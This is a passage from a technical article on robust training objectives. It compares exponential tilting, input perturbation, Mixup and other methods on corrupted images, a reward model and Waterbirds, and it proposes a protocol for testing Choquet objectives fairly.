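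More data from the same source will not help if the test data look unlike anything in training. Hanselle and colleagues compared several robust methods under such shifts. Of these, exponential tilting of the example losses is the closest to a Choquet objective. It also weights examples by their losses, but it is not a Choquet integral, as the second section showed.

The other methods change the data. Input perturbation, a form of Wasserstein DRO, alters each image in three small steps to raise its loss. Another method adds random noise to the inputs, and Mixup blends pairs of examples and their labels. Label smoothing moves some probability from the given label to the others.

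In the image experiment, a ResNet-18 network was trained on 40,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on 19 kinds of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). In the language experiment, a small reward model was trained on 30,331 comparisons showing which of two responses people found more helpful. It was then tested on predicting which response people preferred in conversations about harmlessness. The table shows error rates, and its column headings give the validation data used to choose each method's settings.

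| Method | Images: clean validation | Images: other corruptions | Images: same corruptions | Reward model: helpfulness | Reward model: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Exponential tilting | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Input perturbation | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Random noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
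| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |

Tilting did not help the reward model, and it lowered the image classifier's error only when tilting's settings were chosen using the same corruptions as the test, which a developer would not normally have. Even then, the error fell by just 0.7 points, while input perturbation lowered it by 10.9. With clean validation data, tilting also made the image classifier's confidence slightly more accurate, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.9 to 14.2 points.

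Reweighting clean photographs cannot produce a noisy one, so a Choquet objective on individual examples would probably also do little against these corruptions. But the experiment does not test strong tilts. Hanselle and colleagues measure a tilt by the effective number of examples in a batch, 1/Σwᵢ². Their tuning range for images kept this number above about 115 in a batch of 128, whereas the quadratic φ would give 96 and CVaR at level 0.9 about 13. They had tried stronger tilts in preliminary runs but excluded them because they worsened performance on uncorrupted validation images, without checking whether they helped on corrupted ones.

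Hanselle and colleagues also did not test capacities that depend on which items fail. For example, a developer could train on several families of corruption, treat each family as a group, and use a capacity that accounts for overlap between kinds of noise.

Tilting helped more on Waterbirds, where it weighted the four groups instead of individual images. The table shows final accuracies after 300 passes through the data, averaged over three seeds.

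| Training objective | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6% | 91.0% |
| Fixed equal group weights | 80.6% | 92.9% |
| Best tilt between mean and maximum | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| Maximum group loss in each batch | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| Group DRO with gradual weight updates | 81.4% | 92.8% |

The best tilt clearly improved on the mean, but its lead over the maximum could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Fixed equal weights alone produced four of the 5.8 points gained over ERM. These weights correspond to an additive capacity, so most of the gain on Waterbirds may need neither a tilt nor a non-additive capacity. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so the perfect-fit problem did not eliminate the gains here. Random cropping and flipping of the training images may have prevented an exact fit.

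The choice of validation data mattered as much as the choice of method. Tilting ranked last on the images with clean validation data, but ahead of ERM and label smoothing with validation data from the test corruptions. Random noise and Mixup also swapped places.

Clean data were an especially poor basis for choosing between methods. When Hanselle and colleagues used clean validation data to choose both the method and its settings, the error was 24.4%, although input perturbation tuned on the same data reached 19.5%. When they validated on the other corruptions instead, the chosen model had an error of 16.7%. For the reward model, choosing with helpfulness data led to an error of 48.0%, compared with 38.6% for harmlessness data.

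Combining methods lowered the error further, to 14.8% on images with validation on other corruptions and to 32.1% on the reward model with harmlessness data. Adding more methods did not keep lowering the error, and the best combination on images used three. Shifted validation data helped most when the test corruption was noise. In that case, combinations chosen on clean images had error rates of 36% to 49% across three seeds, compared with 20% to 24% for those chosen on blur, weather and digital effects.

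### A test protocol

A fair test of a Choquet objective needs strong baselines, equal tuning and test data that contain the shift of interest. The following protocol is practical for most projects:

1. Decide in advance what counts as success, such as a gain of three points on the worst group with a loss of at most one point on average. The capacity's own value is a poor measure of success, because it favours the model that trained on it.
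2. Train ERM, CVaR and group DRO as baselines, and add an ordinary average with equal group weights. Use the same network, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation options for all of them.
3. Give every method the same number of settings to try. If the Choquet objective gets 20 combinations of parameters, ERM should also get 20, for example over learning rates, penalties and stopping times.
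4. Tune the length of training for each method. In a pilot study with 25% wrong labels, Hanselle and colleagues found that Mixup beat ERM by 7.2 points after 180 passes through the data, but by only 1.9 when validation data determined when each run stopped. Do not discard settings after a few passes, because the ranking after 20 passes was almost the reverse of the ranking after 180.
5. Use one kind of shift for validation and another for the final test, such as the different hospitals or families of corruption suggested earlier. Keep an unshifted test set too, to measure what the caution costs.
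6. Repeat the leading settings with at least five random seeds, and report the spread.
7. Report the size, mean loss and error rate of every group, with confidence intervals. CVaR curves can show differences within groups. A single worst-group figure can hide a change in which group is worst.
8. Record the average weight that each item received under the Choquet objective, and train once more with those weights fixed. If this model does equally well, the gain came from the weights themselves, and an ordinary weighted average is enough.
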